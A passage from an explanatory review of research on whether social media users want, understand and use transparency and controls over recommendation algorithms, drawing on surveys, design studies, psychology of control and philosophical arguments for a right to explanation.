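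Some testers wanted fuller explanations or a quicker way to edit many interests at once. Others worried about what the shuffle button would do to their algorithm. The score shows that people could find and use the buttons, but testing a mock-up can't show whether the buttons would improve anyone's feed.

### Do people want to know how the algorithm works?

Users mostly want to know how a recommendation system affects them and what they can do about it. The strongest evidence comes from Luria's third mock-up, where participants skipped a short explanation of how the algorithm works to reach the part where they could change things. The Reels users also tended to ask for explanations they could act on.

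In practice, users often need to know something about how the system works to know what to do. For example, to avoid the mistake of leaving an angry comment under post B, a user has to know that comments can raise a post's score, but not the exact weight or the design of the neural network.

People may therefore underrate some of the information they need. Luria's participants ranked the system's goals near the bottom, but those goals determine the weights, and the weights determine whether an angry comment backfires. A report covering only the topics people ranked highly would teach them a lot about their data, but they could still make this mistake.

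### What a yes in a survey is worth

It is easy to support transparency in a survey. Censuswide's respondents did not have to read an explanation or find a settings page, and nobody asked what they would give up in return. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the same survey, 65% wished they had "more control over the algorithm and the content I see", and 36% felt in control of these things. Because the statements combined the algorithm with the content, someone who only wanted fewer unpleasant videos could have agreed that they wanted more control.

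While 69% of respondents wanted more insight, 40% said they did not understand how algorithms work on social media. At least 29% must therefore have wanted more insight without saying that they lacked understanding. Perhaps they knew roughly how feeds work and were curious about their own, or were just being agreeable.

The poll's sponsors had reasons to want these answers. Cybersmile's *Protecting Users From Harmful Social Media Algorithms* (2026) launched a campaign for full user control of algorithms as a basic right, and one stated purpose of the poll was to "establish appetite for control". The campaign also drew on an experiment in which volunteers used eight new accounts to see how soon harmful content appeared. Cybersmile described this as a test of neutral behaviour, but the volunteers watched harmful videos two or three times, which a recommender system would probably treat as interest.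 The poll deserves more trust than the experiment because it was separate and Censuswide's sample was nationally representative.

A marketing company has reached a similar conclusion. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* covers a survey of 2,000 regular users in the UK and US by MTM, a consultancy owned by Brave Bison. The survey pointed to a clear appetite for transparency and control. People who felt more in control of their feeds were more satisfied, and 5.2 times as likely to say they were open to advertising. Brave Bison's *Generation Algorithm* (2026), which advises brands on how to profit from this demand, went further and called it a "universal demand for user autonomy".

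A campaign for regulation and a company that sells marketing both benefit from evidence that users want control, so neither is a good check on the other. CDT also has a stake, since Luria's report recommends that platforms publish stand-alone reports on their algorithms. But the report's participants spoke at length in their own words, and some of what they said, such as that technical detail bored them, did little to help the case for fuller disclosure.

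Open-ended answers also reduce the problem of easy agreement, because respondents aren't given a statement to agree with. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults for *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* and found that their written comments criticized algorithms and called for more transparency. But the respondents had just searched their feeds for notices about why certain posts were there, so transparency was already on their minds.

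Researchers can also change the task so that participants are less likely to give answers that make them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a study of young adults, some of whom said they wanted one kind of news but engaged with another. The researchers asked these participants to design a feed for an invented person. Participants blamed the gap on the ranking, saying they cared about quality while the algorithm prioritized engagement. Nobody seems to have used this method to study users' wish for transparency.

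When Ofcom (2025) tested controls over recommended content with children, around 90% said they would like platforms to offer such choices at sign-up. During a task with a feed, 29% disliked at least one post, but only 5% clicked "Not interested" on one. Some of the others may have seen nothing they minded, so the low figure does not mean the children were insincere about wanting controls, but it does suggest that few of them would use the button often.

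CDT later tried another way to get past people's quick approval of a proposal, by walking them through what it would involve. For *What Kids and Parents Want* (Luria and Bhatia, November 2025), researchers turned each of 15 ideas from child-safety bills into a visual scenario and worked with 45 teenagers and parents. Bhatia and Luria report in *Congress' Child Safety Bills Sound Good. Families Suggest They Won't Work* (2026) that enthusiasm often faded once families pictured themselves uploading a photo to prove their age or approving every new contact.

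The teenagers did not like the idea of limiting algorithmic feeds either. Route Fifty's *How parents and teens feel about state efforts to regulate social media* (2025) quotes the study as finding "little enthusiasm" for limits, because teenagers thought algorithmic feeds matched their interests better than chronological ones. All of them either preferred an algorithmic feed or wanted a choice. Parents worried more about endless scrolling, and they too preferred detailed tools for shaping a feed over a ban.

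These families were reacting to restrictions, and the researchers did not ask them to rank what they wanted to know, so the study doesn't contradict Luria's earlier findings. It includes people who were content with their feeds and confident that they could steer them, a group that is easy to miss in polls about wanting more control. The teenagers said they could influence their recommendations, for example by flagging posts as not interesting. One thought it was partly up to users to correct what the algorithm showed them, saying "It's not all on the app." The researchers did not check whether the feeds had changed.

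## Why do users ask for understanding and control together?

People who want to know more about their feeds usually want to change something as well. In *‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa*, Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022) set out to study transparency but ended up studying control too. They asked Facebook users in Belgium to invent ways of making news recommendations more transparent, built a mock-up from the results and showed it to a second group. The first group said that information they couldn't act on would frustrate them, and the second group said they couldn't make good use of controls without knowing what the controls did.

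### Two workshops about Facebook

Sixteen people signed up for the workshops and eleven came. The researchers had advertised a study of reading news on social media, and left the word "algorithm" out of the advert to avoid biasing people. For a week before the first workshop, participants noted the news in their Facebook feeds, when someone had posted it and where in the feed it appeared, which let them notice the ordering for themselves.

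In the first workshop, participants listed everything they thought Facebook might use to score a post and sorted the list into groups. One group was facts that users had provided, such as age or relationship status. Another was "derived data", which the platform could work out from behaviour, and most people thought this was fair. The last group, which they called "Big Brother", included data such as location, browsing history and the contents of private messages. Two people suspected Facebook of spying through their microphones or cameras, though the moderators told them there was no evidence of eavesdropping. Participants disagreed about what should be private. One thought that sharing a post was public but that clicking a link should stay private. All of them wanted more control over how the platform collected and used data, including data they had provided themselves.

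Two weeks later, after looking at Facebook's ad preferences page, which lists the interests Facebook thinks a user has, the same people designed features. In small groups they voted on 16 goals, such as showing the weights behind a post's rank or letting users prioritise a topic, and then sketched ways to achieve the ones they cared about most. Nearly everyone wanted to know why posts appeared in the order they did, and nearly everyone wanted to see the profile Facebook had built of them and how Facebook had arrived at it. They came up with a dashboard for viewing and editing the profile, several versions of a "why this?" button, and a "surprise me" button for people who feared that the system would pigeonhole them.

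Many of the designs paired an explanation with something the user could change. One participant said that information without any way to change things "would be frustrating to me", and another said, "[Transparency] is meant for control." At a minimum, people wanted to correct the system's wrong conclusions about them. The researchers had already introduced the idea of control through some of the goal cards, but they had based the cards on what the same people said in the first workshop.

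### A news app with no recommender behind it

The researchers turned the sketches into a clickable mock-up of a personalised news app, News For You, with four sets of features. They added the privacy hub themselves, because EU data-protection law requires an app like this to tell people what data it collects.

| Feature | What it told people | What it offered to change |
|---|---|---|
| "Why this" button | The categories attached to an article, with those matching the reader's profile highlighted | The categories in the profile, on a linked page |
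| Ranking weights and sliders | A score for each article and a chart of the factors behind it | The importance of recency, popularity and particular topics |
| Thumbs up and down | Nothing | Whether to show more or fewer similar articles |
| Privacy hub | What data the app would collect and why, and the reader's legal rights | Data settings, through direct links |

Twenty-four new participants did simple tasks on a laptop, saying what they thought each button meant, and then talked about their news habits. Eighteen were women and fifteen were social science students, so they don't represent news readers in general.

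Most of them criticised the thumbs, which the researchers had included because they were easy to use. People couldn't tell how much difference a click would make. One woman disliked "trivial" political news but was very interested in "real" political news, and couldn't tell whether rejecting a trivial story would also remove the real ones. "I don't know how [the thumbs] are defined," she said. "What do they imply?" Another participant said that once he started "turning those dials" he would "really need to know how it works".

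Storms and colleagues concluded that transparency and control depend on each other. Their evidence is mostly about how people expected to feel. Participants didn't move a slider and see how their news changed over the following week, or live with an explanation they couldn't act on.

Later interviews about people's experience of real services support the point about frustration. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people, 12 of them students, for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*. Fourteen recognised that actions such as likes, blocks and searches could affect their recommendations, but 12 of the 19 felt they had little control. One said that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control". The researchers then showed participants a mock-up that included a diary of how a user's past actions had changed the recommendations. Five objected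 that they could read the diary but not edit it. Another said that disclosure without control was "still frustrating when powerless to act".

### Where the two wishes come apart

Some of what people did with News For You doesn't fit the idea that they want understanding and control equally.

The workshop participants had asked to see ranking weights, so the mock-up showed them. The researchers used "weight" to mean an article's total score, like the 0.70 that put post B at the top of the feed in the earlier example. People found these scores hard to understand, even though they could click on one to see a chart of what had gone into it. A score means little until a reader knows what the other posts scored and where the points came from.

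Most people were more interested in changing the recommendations than in knowing how the app chose them. They asked "why" mainly when it got something wrong. Luria's participants had also gone past the explanation to what they could change.

A few people used a control to gain understanding. The sliders were meant for changing a profile, but they also displayed it. One participant thought the sliders looked too complicated but still wanted to open them to find out "what does the algorithm actually think of me?"

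Controls also made people think they understood when they might not. When the researchers asked one woman whether she knew why the app had suggested certain articles, she said she did, because "you can configure everything yourself", though she had seen only that settings existed. Storms and colleagues worry that people who feel in control will lose interest in how a system works. That would be worse if the settings did nothing, as in other researchers' placebo experiments.

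People showed polite interest in the privacy hub. Almost none of them normally read privacy notices, and one man saw no point in reading them because his only choice was to agree or go without the service. Many people liked the hub's links to the settings, but nearly all preferred to reach the settings from inside the app once they learned they could.

People mostly wanted to understand the app when something had gone wrong and they wanted to fix it, so what they needed to know depended on the problem.

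### Getting rid of one kind of video

Suppose Ines keeps seeing videos of car crashes and wants fewer of them. Unless she gets lucky, she has to find out why the videos appear, choose a response, predict its effect, and check whether it worked. Each step takes different knowledge, and her attempt can fail at any of them.

### What is causing the videos?

A user's own behaviour is the most obvious explanation for an unwelcome recommendation. For *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), researchers interviewed 15 people, one of whom had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept seeing them. Another hated getting horror at night but did watch it during the day, so the system had identified a real interest but recommended it at the wrong time. The researchers also noted that a platform may promote upsetting content because it keeps people engaged,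 not because it has misread the user.

For *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people about services such as YouTube, Netflix, Amazon and Spotify, and asked them to explain recommendations they found irrelevant or annoying. Several of the participants' explanations could apply to Ines. Each calls for a different remedy, and the remedies below would have a fair chance, but no guarantee, of working on a typical feed.

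| Possible cause of the crash videos | What might reduce them |
|---|---|
| She clicked on one by accident, or out of boredom | Deleting it from her watch history |
| She used to like them and has gone off them | Deleting older history, or watching other things for a while |
| A relative uses the same account | Setting up a separate profile |
| Her account is new, and the platform is still trying things out on her | Watching and liking other things |
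| They are popular with everybody | Muting a word, or blocking the accounts that post them |
| Somebody paid to promote them | Hiding the ad, or changing her ad settings |

If she picks the wrong cause, she wastes her effort. Clearing her searches won't help if her brother is watching crash videos on the same account. A friend may also be the cause. *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026) is about memes shared between friends that then affect the recipients' feeds. A recipient who blamed their own scrolling would try to change the wrong person's behaviour.

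To get this right, Ines needs to know which of the inputs she can affect is bringing in the videos. An explanation such as "popular in your area" could be true and still leave her with nothing to change in her own behaviour.

### What can she do about it?

Ines also has to know which actions the platform offers and which one suits the cause. Ghori and colleagues found that people's knowledge of this was patchy. One woman had never thought of YouTube's like button as a way to tell the system anything, although she used another option to get rid of scary videos.

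A second interviewee used the music service Pandora and understood its buttons well. They explained that a thumbs down on a band's cover of a song could remove the whole band from the playlist. They had learned from their wife how to reject only that track, but considered the option hard to find.

Few of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed had explored the settings of the services they used. Some didn't expect the settings to help, some couldn't find them, and one didn't know they existed.

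Even a user who knows what would work may be unwilling to do it. In the meme study, people could block a friend or leave a chat, but either would have strained the friendship. Choosing "Not Interested" avoided that strain, but they doubted that it did anything.

### What will the button do?

Once Ines has chosen a button, she needs some idea of how strongly, how widely and for how long it will work. The woman who disliked trivial political news got stuck here. She had a button for "fewer articles like this", but its effect depended on what the app counted as "like this". She might see an article as trivial, while the app might have filed it under politics, the politician's name or the newspaper that published it. If the label was politics, a thumbs down would have reduced the serious political stories too.

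The mock-up's "why this" button listed each article's categories, which was part of the information she lacked. If it had listed "politics", she would have learned not to use the thumbs, which would have kept her from making her feed worse but would not have improved it. She might also have learned that the app had no category for triviality, so none of its settings could have given her what she wanted.

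Buttons on real platforms raise the same difficulty. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants had marked posts "Not interested", the most common way of deliberately giving the system feedback. They did so for various reasons, including dull subjects, ads and poor quality, but the platform receives the same press each time. Someone who loves fashion may still dislike a particular fashion post. According to Dong, Chen and colleagues in *A Necessary Evil* (2026), Jihyeong Hong and colleagues studied this button on Instagram and found that users disagreed about which people and which content their feedback would affect.

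Users can predict the effect of an action more easily when the platform treats it as a rule, as X does with muted words. Ines could mute "crash" there and be fairly sure of the result without knowing how the ranking model works, though she would also lose posts about stock market crashes. This qualifies Storms and colleagues' finding that control requires transparency. People need to know what the control does, which is often much simpler than how the feed works, and a platform could explain it in a sentence if the control did something definite.

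### Did it work?

Suppose that, on average, three in every twenty of Ines's videos show a crash. She presses "Not interested", and only one of the next twenty does. The button may have worked, but the drop could also be chance. If the button did nothing and each video still had an independent 15% chance of showing a crash, she would see one or none in about 18% of 20-video sessions.

A short test would give her too little evidence, so she could wait for 200 videos. If nothing had changed, she would expect about 30 crashes, and a count of ten would be hard to attribute to chance. But that may take several days, and if her own viewing, the news or the platform's weights also change in that time, she can't separate their effects from the button's.

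Users often can't tell whether their actions change their feeds. According to Dong and colleagues, Hong's Instagram users struggled to connect later changes in their feeds with any particular action. In the meme study, most people could not tell whether "Not Interested" affected their recommendations, so they rejected only specific posts or scrolled past, and put up with the memes. One of Ghori and colleagues' interviewees had deleted searches, unsubscribed from channels and removed videos from a "watch later" list. The interviewee guessed that all this helped by about 50%, but thought that deleting the searches made no real difference. That may be right, but someone who makes several changes together can't easily tell which one worked.

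The people who tried News For You were confident they would notice if the app ignored their preferences. Storms and colleagues suspected these users were overestimating themselves, and the arithmetic for Ines supports that suspicion.

People can also be too ready to explain a result. Rezk, Simkute and colleagues (2024), in *Agency Aspirations*, built a fictional news recommender, NAIRS, and tested it with 16 people recruited through a British university. NAIRS recorded how they responded to a series of stories and gave each of them one of 16 "news personality types", such as "The Loyal Scroller". Participants could then keep the type or choose another. During a second round of stories, NAIRS told all of them that it was overriding their type. The researchers later conceded that their test for a mismatch may have been too strict. But most participants found good reasons for the override, for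 example that their interests varied or that the system had now had longer to learn about them. One said that the new type was "like my real self". If people can find good reasons for a change that may have come from an overly strict threshold, their sense that a setting has worked is weak evidence that it has.

People can use a light switch without an explanation because they see the light come on. Similarly, some of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed felt in control of recommendations when something they did made an immediate and visible difference. When the effect is slow or faint, someone else may need to check it for them. Dong and colleagues watched 11 teenagers use the privacy and safety settings on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and concluded that platforms should be responsible for showing that a protective action has taken effect and will last. Ines would then not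 have to do the counting herself, provided she could trust what the platform told her.

### People act on what they believe

Few people work through these steps deliberately. They act on their idea of how the recommender works, and Ghori and colleagues collected many examples. One interviewee avoided searching for things outside their usual interests, such as cat food for a friend, because it might affect their recommendations. Another, unhappy with some political videos, picked the direct opposite so that the system would learn "you like MSNBC not Fox News". Others refreshed the page until something better came up, switched to a second account, or turned off data collection.

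Ghori and colleagues interpreted these habits using psychology's theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act when they intend to and believe they can. This fits Pew's 2018 survey, in which people who believed they had control were also more likely to try to use it.

The interviews are good evidence that beliefs guide actions, because people gave their beliefs as the reasons for what they did, but they are weaker evidence that the beliefs were true. Ghori and colleagues called their participants' understanding sophisticated, largely because the explanations resembled the main families of recommendation algorithm, such as those that match a user with similar users. They did not compare anyone's beliefs with how YouTube or Netflix worked, or check whether the recommendations had changed. They also recruited their participants on Reddit, and acknowledged that these people probably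 knew more about technology than most internet users.

Even in this group, the majority said that when they got a recommendation they didn't want, they did nothing.

### Effort and convenience

Recommender systems are popular partly because they save people the work of choosing, and every control adds some of that work back. One person who tried News For You did not want to spend time keeping track of the information that reached him, but if a system was going to make choices for him, he wanted a say in them.

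About half of the 24 participants were eager to fine-tune their interests with the sliders, while others found this daunting or "too much work". The minority who liked the thumbs hoped the app would learn from their clicks and set the sliders for them. Some wanted it to learn from what they read, with no action on their part.

Controls that are easier to use tend to have less predictable effects. The thumbs took one click, but people were unsure what they had asked for. The sliders were more specific, but people had to open a panel and think about how much they cared about recency. Like the thumbs, "Not interested" is popular largely because it is easy to use, and one participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* praised it for taking "just one extra step".

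Leaving a feed alone can be sensible. If Ines sees three crash videos in a session and spends two seconds scrolling past each, she loses six seconds. She would need 50 sessions to recover five minutes spent in the settings, or 100 if she had only an even chance of finding something that worked. She has more reason to act if the videos distress her, as they might if she had been in a crash. People with the strongest reasons to change a feed may therefore be a small share of users, and counting how many people use a setting would understate its value to them.

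Rezk and colleagues set out to measure the gap between what people say about control and what they do. In earlier surveys and interviews with 211 people in the UK aged 16 to 34, they had found a strong wish for more transparency and agency. Participants in the later study used "agency" interchangeably with "control" and "choice". Most of the 16 were pleased that NAIRS let them change their news personality type, but only seven did so.

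Some of the nine who kept their types did so for reasons that had little to do with effort. Some agreed with the type, and one said they would have changed it if something had been "really wrong". Another distrusted the system and did not want to "feed into it more than it already knows about me", and another thought a single session left too little room to experiment. Some of the people who complained about extra work had made a change, including one who expected to try for a few days and then stop caring what type the system gave them.

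The researchers rightly thought it too simple to call this a gap between intention and behaviour, since leaving a correct setting alone is a good use of control. But the study also provides little evidence about everyday use, because participants had about 20 minutes with an unfamiliar system and no reason to expect to see its recommendations again.

Storms and colleagues suggest letting new users choose between detailed controls and a more automatic system. This would suit people who already know how much work they are willing to do. But the people who tried News For You mostly asked "why" when a recommendation looked wrong, and new users have not yet seen any that look wrong.

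## Is understanding worth having when nothing can be changed?

Suppose a platform gives Ines a full and true explanation of the car-crash videos in her feed. The videos are popular in her area, the system shows popular videos to everyone there, and no setting will change that. She now understands her feed better but has no more actual control over it. Some psychologists would say she has still gained a kind of control. Some philosophers would instead value the explanation because people need explanations to defend their interests or to know themselves.

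### Control as a state of mind

In 1973 the psychologist James Averill reviewed research on how control affects stress and divided control into three kinds. People have behavioural control when they can act directly on their surroundings, decisional control when they can choose among courses of action, and cognitive control when they can reduce their uncertainty about events and find meaning in them. On a feed, muting a word gives a user behavioural control, and a choice between ranked and chronological order gives decisional control. An explanation by itself can give only cognitive control.

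Later research suggested that the three kinds of control can't replace one another (Averill, 1983, *This Week's Citation Classic*), which implies that a platform couldn't make up for missing settings with good explanations. Nor do their effects simply add up, because one kind may strengthen, cancel or even reverse the effect of another. A nervous passenger may relax on taking the wheel, but for some people on some occasions, control makes stress worse.

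The scheme leaves open whether an explanation without settings would soothe Ines or annoy her. A theory published nine years later is more specific.

### Adjusting to a feed

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, distinguished primary control, changing the world to suit oneself, from secondary control, changing oneself to suit the world. They argued that many passive or withdrawn people, whom some psychologists thought had given up on control, were still seeking it by other means, such as identifying with someone powerful or trusting to luck. Two other means, prediction and interpretation, depend on information, so an explanation of a feed might help with them.

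| | Primary control: changing the feed | Secondary control: living with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Ines learns that crash videos follow her searches for traffic news, so she stops searching | She learns that they follow big accidents, so she expects them and they upset her less |
| Interpretation | She works out that her brother's viewing brings them, and sets up her own profile | She learns that everyone nearby gets them, and stops wondering what the feed thinks of her |

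People seem to cope better with trouble they can predict. In experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer that Rothbaum and colleagues cite, people who heard loud noise at fixed intervals made fewer errors on a frustrating task than people who heard the same amount of noise at random times. People also work hard to interpret what they can't change. In a separate study of 29 people paralysed in accidents, all had asked "Why me?" and 28 had found an answer.

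An interpretation can comfort someone even if it is false, while a prediction has to be right to help. The paralysed people's answers included chance, fate and the belief that God had a reason. A folk theory might therefore give Ines as much interpretive control as the platform's own account, and perhaps more. In a 1976 experiment, people all used the same technique for staying calm during a violent film. Those who thought the technique was their own reported more confidence than those who credited it to the experimenter.

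Secondary control is therefore a form of perceived control, as the subtitle of the 1982 article indicates. Rothbaum and colleagues don't insist on the word "control". They care whether people who seem to have given up are in fact working to fit in with their surroundings.

They also say that people are most likely to feel they have no control at all when they expect to be able to change something and then can't, or when they have no chance to prepare for it or make sense of it. Suppose the platform tells Ines that she gets crash videos because she watched one in March, but won't let her delete it from her history. She then knows of a cause that would be easy to remove, but she can't remove it. The explanation "Popular in your area" should be easier to live with, because it doesn't suggest that she could do anything.

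The theory offers another reason why so few people use their settings. People who have often failed at something sometimes stop trying, even when they think they have a good chance, to avoid another disappointment. Someone who has pressed "Not interested" many times without result might ignore a new button that works. An explanation could make this worse by helping people settle for a feed they could have changed. Rothbaum and colleagues accept that people can overvalue secondary control, and they define good adjustment as knowing when to use primary control and when to use secondary. To help with that, an explanation would have to separate the causes a user can affect from those they can't.

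The evidence comes mostly from laboratory tasks and people dealing with disasters, rather than from feeds. Rothbaum and colleagues concede that few studies had asked people whether accepting a situation made them feel more in control.

### A right to know the rules

A user with no useful settings can still use an understanding of the feed to complain, vote or support a campaign. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases a moral right to explanations on uses like these. The article begins with Josef K., whom the state arrests and executes in Kafka's novel *The Trial* without ever telling him the charge. It then turns to Washington, D.C., where the school system fired teachers based on scores from a proprietary model that nobody could explain to them.

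Vredenburgh thinks that such people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules (representation), adapt their behaviour to the rules to reach their goals (agency), and challenge mistakes and unfair decisions (accountability). For agency, people need a causal explanation, which tells them what someone in their position would have to do to get a different result. For representation and accountability, they need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the reasons for thinking it a good one.

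If Ines has no settings to change, a causal explanation is of little use to her, but a normative one might be. She may think that a platform shouldn't reward popularity so heavily in a town that has just had a fatal accident, and she can say so to the company, a regulator or a local newspaper. To do that, she has to know the rule exists, and it helps to know how the company defends it.

Vredenburgh argues that people need the reasons as well as the facts. One example is Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants who learned the same fact but had no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing. This is a reason to doubt that platforms should leave their goals out of their explanations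 just because Luria's participants ranked them low. People who assume they already know why a rule exists are unlikely to notice when the reason is bad.

An explanation of the general rule can be enough to expose a mistake. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian welfare system that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing, the system would record an income of $1,000 in every fortnight and could calculate that they owed money for the months without earnings. Anyone who knows the method can see the error without reading the code or the person's file.

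Vredenburgh's right requires a high-level account of the rules, such as how much the platform values a share and why, with free expert help for people who can't use the account alone. It doesn't require anyone to explain why a model gave post B a 0.05 chance of being shared.

The right applies only in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't reasonably avoid, because they wield coercive or manipulative power or distribute goods that justice requires people to have. Vredenburgh mentions the algorithms that influence which news people read, but Ines can close the app. A video-maker whose income depends on the feed has a stronger claim, and so might someone who gets all their news there. But Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation.

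In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar starts from the power of the decision-maker and argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be. If deciding what billions of people see counts as governing power, this requirement applies even to platforms that any single user could leave.

### What the feed took you for

Brown argues that users have a more personal reason to want explanations, because explanations help people be authentic. In Brown's account, authenticity includes understanding oneself and acting on the desires one endorses on reflection, rather than whatever one happens to want at the time. Brown imagines a lawyer who took up law to please her parents but would rather be a painter. She has to realise that she wants to paint before she can act on that desire.

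Recommendations can lead people to realise things about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown also imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose feed fills with LGBTQ+ content. Hao concludes that he behaves like a member of that community and decides to explore this side of himself. But the system may have been responding only to his address in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population.

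The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people shouldn't hand over questions about their own minds to algorithms. Brown replies that Hao and House don't do this, because they use what they see to raise questions that only they can answer. But they can only raise those questions well if they know what the recommendation was based on. "Users like you have engaged with similar content" is useless to Hao unless it specifies how those users are like him, such as whether they watch the same things or only live in the same place.

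Hao wants to decide how to live, and a true explanation of his feed would help him do that even if the feed stayed the same. His is the clearest case of understanding that is worth having even without settings to change. But the explanation has to be true. Farah's mistaken explanation also made sense of her feed, and because of it she saw less of her family.

People who know why their feed tempts them may still give in rather than act on the desires they endorse. Brown cites an experiment in which researchers let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without any reward for doing so, 78% set limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A control helped these people, and for the same reason Brown wants recommenders that ask people what they want to see, and suggests surveys, feeds from outside providers and systems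 that users can instruct in conversation.

With more control, people might also learn less about themselves. If House had chosen all her own playlists, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic one. Brown thinks designers could reduce this risk by keeping the system's guesses about users and showing users those guesses. For example, a platform could tell someone that they often engage with content popular with the LGBTQ+ community and ask whether they would like more. That would preserve the chance of discovery and explain the feed, though the question could expose a teenager whose parents check their phone.

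### Do clicks misrepresent people?

Brown's case for control assumes that what people do on a platform is a poor guide to what they would endorse. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* offers a test, using American social media users aged 18 to 24. They had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and engage with any they liked. Then they saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more.

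The researchers built part of this result into the study by keeping only people who showed a gap. They say that earlier work had already proved the gap exists and that they wanted to know how people made sense of it. Of the 38 people who reached that check, 34 showed a gap, but this supports Brown less strongly than the count suggests, because a person only had to engage with a low-quality post and then give its type one coin or none. Ten coins across eight posts is 1.25 each, so someone who gave one coin was close to an even split and had hardly rejected that type of post.

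In interviews, 21 people each chose and ordered posts for one of three invented users, such as a young activist. The researchers excluded one participant because of poor data. The feeds made by the other 20 were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random feeds were. These participants put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed posts from left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did. Because the users were invented, the feeds show what participants thought suitable for somebody else, which may differ from what they want in their own feeds.

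Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them did so on purpose, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news outlets were reliable and ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. A slider marked "trustworthy" might have helped them, but letting them choose their own sources would not have. The researchers took this as a reason not to leave all the curation to users.

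The study supports a modest version of Brown's premise, that young adults often click on news they wouldn't recommend. It is weaker evidence that they would endorse a different feed for themselves. Participants who felt more in control also tended to be more satisfied. One of the most satisfied wrote "I and I alone curate my own feed and content", which can't be true of an algorithmically ranked feed.

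One participant gained some self-understanding without any settings to change, realising after the interview that their "For You" page wasn't always full of things they cared about or agreed with. Another suspected that feeds change people as well as reflect them, so that users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed". If that is right, Hao can't treat his feed simply as evidence of who he already was.

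### Seeing without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the idea that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency, including that it may have no connection with power and that people can look inside a system without understanding it.

The lack of power is a serious problem for Vredenburgh's argument. If someone had told Josef K. the charge and the court had still refused to hear him, he would have understood more but been executed anyway. An explanation makes a decision-maker accountable only if somebody can demand an answer. Kemper and Kolkman similarly argue in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. That audience needn't include Ines, because a few researchers, journalists and regulators could read a platform's weights and object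 on behalf of people who never would. Vredenburgh's argument therefore holds where such people exist and the platform has to respond to them, but a page of explanation that nobody can act on wouldn't satisfy it.

This objection doesn't affect Brown's argument about self-understanding, because the argument doesn't require Hao to have power over the platform. It is more vulnerable to the problem that seeing isn't understanding, since a platform could publish everything it has and still be unable to tell him why a neural network grouped him with certain users. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brown accepts that the technical means to explain the most sophisticated recommenders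 don't yet exist, so Hao may not be able to get a true explanation, even though it would be valuable to him.

Users' frustration counts most against the psychological argument. Storms and colleagues' workshop participants expected to be frustrated by information they couldn't act on, and if an explanation is supposed to help by making people feel better, it fails when they feel worse. The theory of secondary control can account for this, since the participants were designing features for a feed and so expected to change something. But only experiments can show whether users who didn't expect to change anything would feel better with an explanation than without one. Frustration is a much weaker objection to the philosophical arguments, because people can be upset to learn that a rule is unfair, or that they have misread their feed, and still be better off knowing.

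Disclosure can also shift responsibility to users, because a platform that has told people how their feed works can blame them for what they see. Ananny and Crawford warn that transparency puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find the information and interpret it. The psychological argument does not rule this out, since secondary control means adjusting to one's circumstances, and helping users accept a feed may cost a company less than improving it. Brown's position, that companies should build recommenders people can question and direct, is better, but users would still have to do the questioning and directing.

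Vredenburgh's argument is the strongest here, because it places the duty to explain on the decision-maker and requires reasons as well as causes. If Ines had watched crash videos herself, a platform could truthfully tell her that she was seeing more because she had watched three of them to the end. It could also truthfully say that it ranks videos by how long people watch, because longer viewing brings in more advertising. She would probably blame herself if she heard only the first explanation, while the second would give her a reason to object to what the company does.

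## Does knowing more about a feed give people more control?

A good explanation of how Ines's video feed works could make her aware that software ranks the videos, help her understand why the feed shows her car crashes, make her feel more in control, or lead her to use it differently. None of these guarantees actual control, since she might feel more confident and then press a button that doesn't change her feed.

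Researchers have mostly measured awareness, feelings and people's own accounts of what they do. They have seldom checked whether anyone's feed changed.

### Seeing what the feed had left out

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues built FeedVis, a Facebook app that showed people the stories that Facebook's ranking had hidden from them. They recruited 40 people around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to match the American population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. To find out who knew about the ranking without giving it away, they asked participants whether a public story from a hypothetical friend would appear in their feeds. Of the 40, 25 did not know that Facebook filtered stories. They thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

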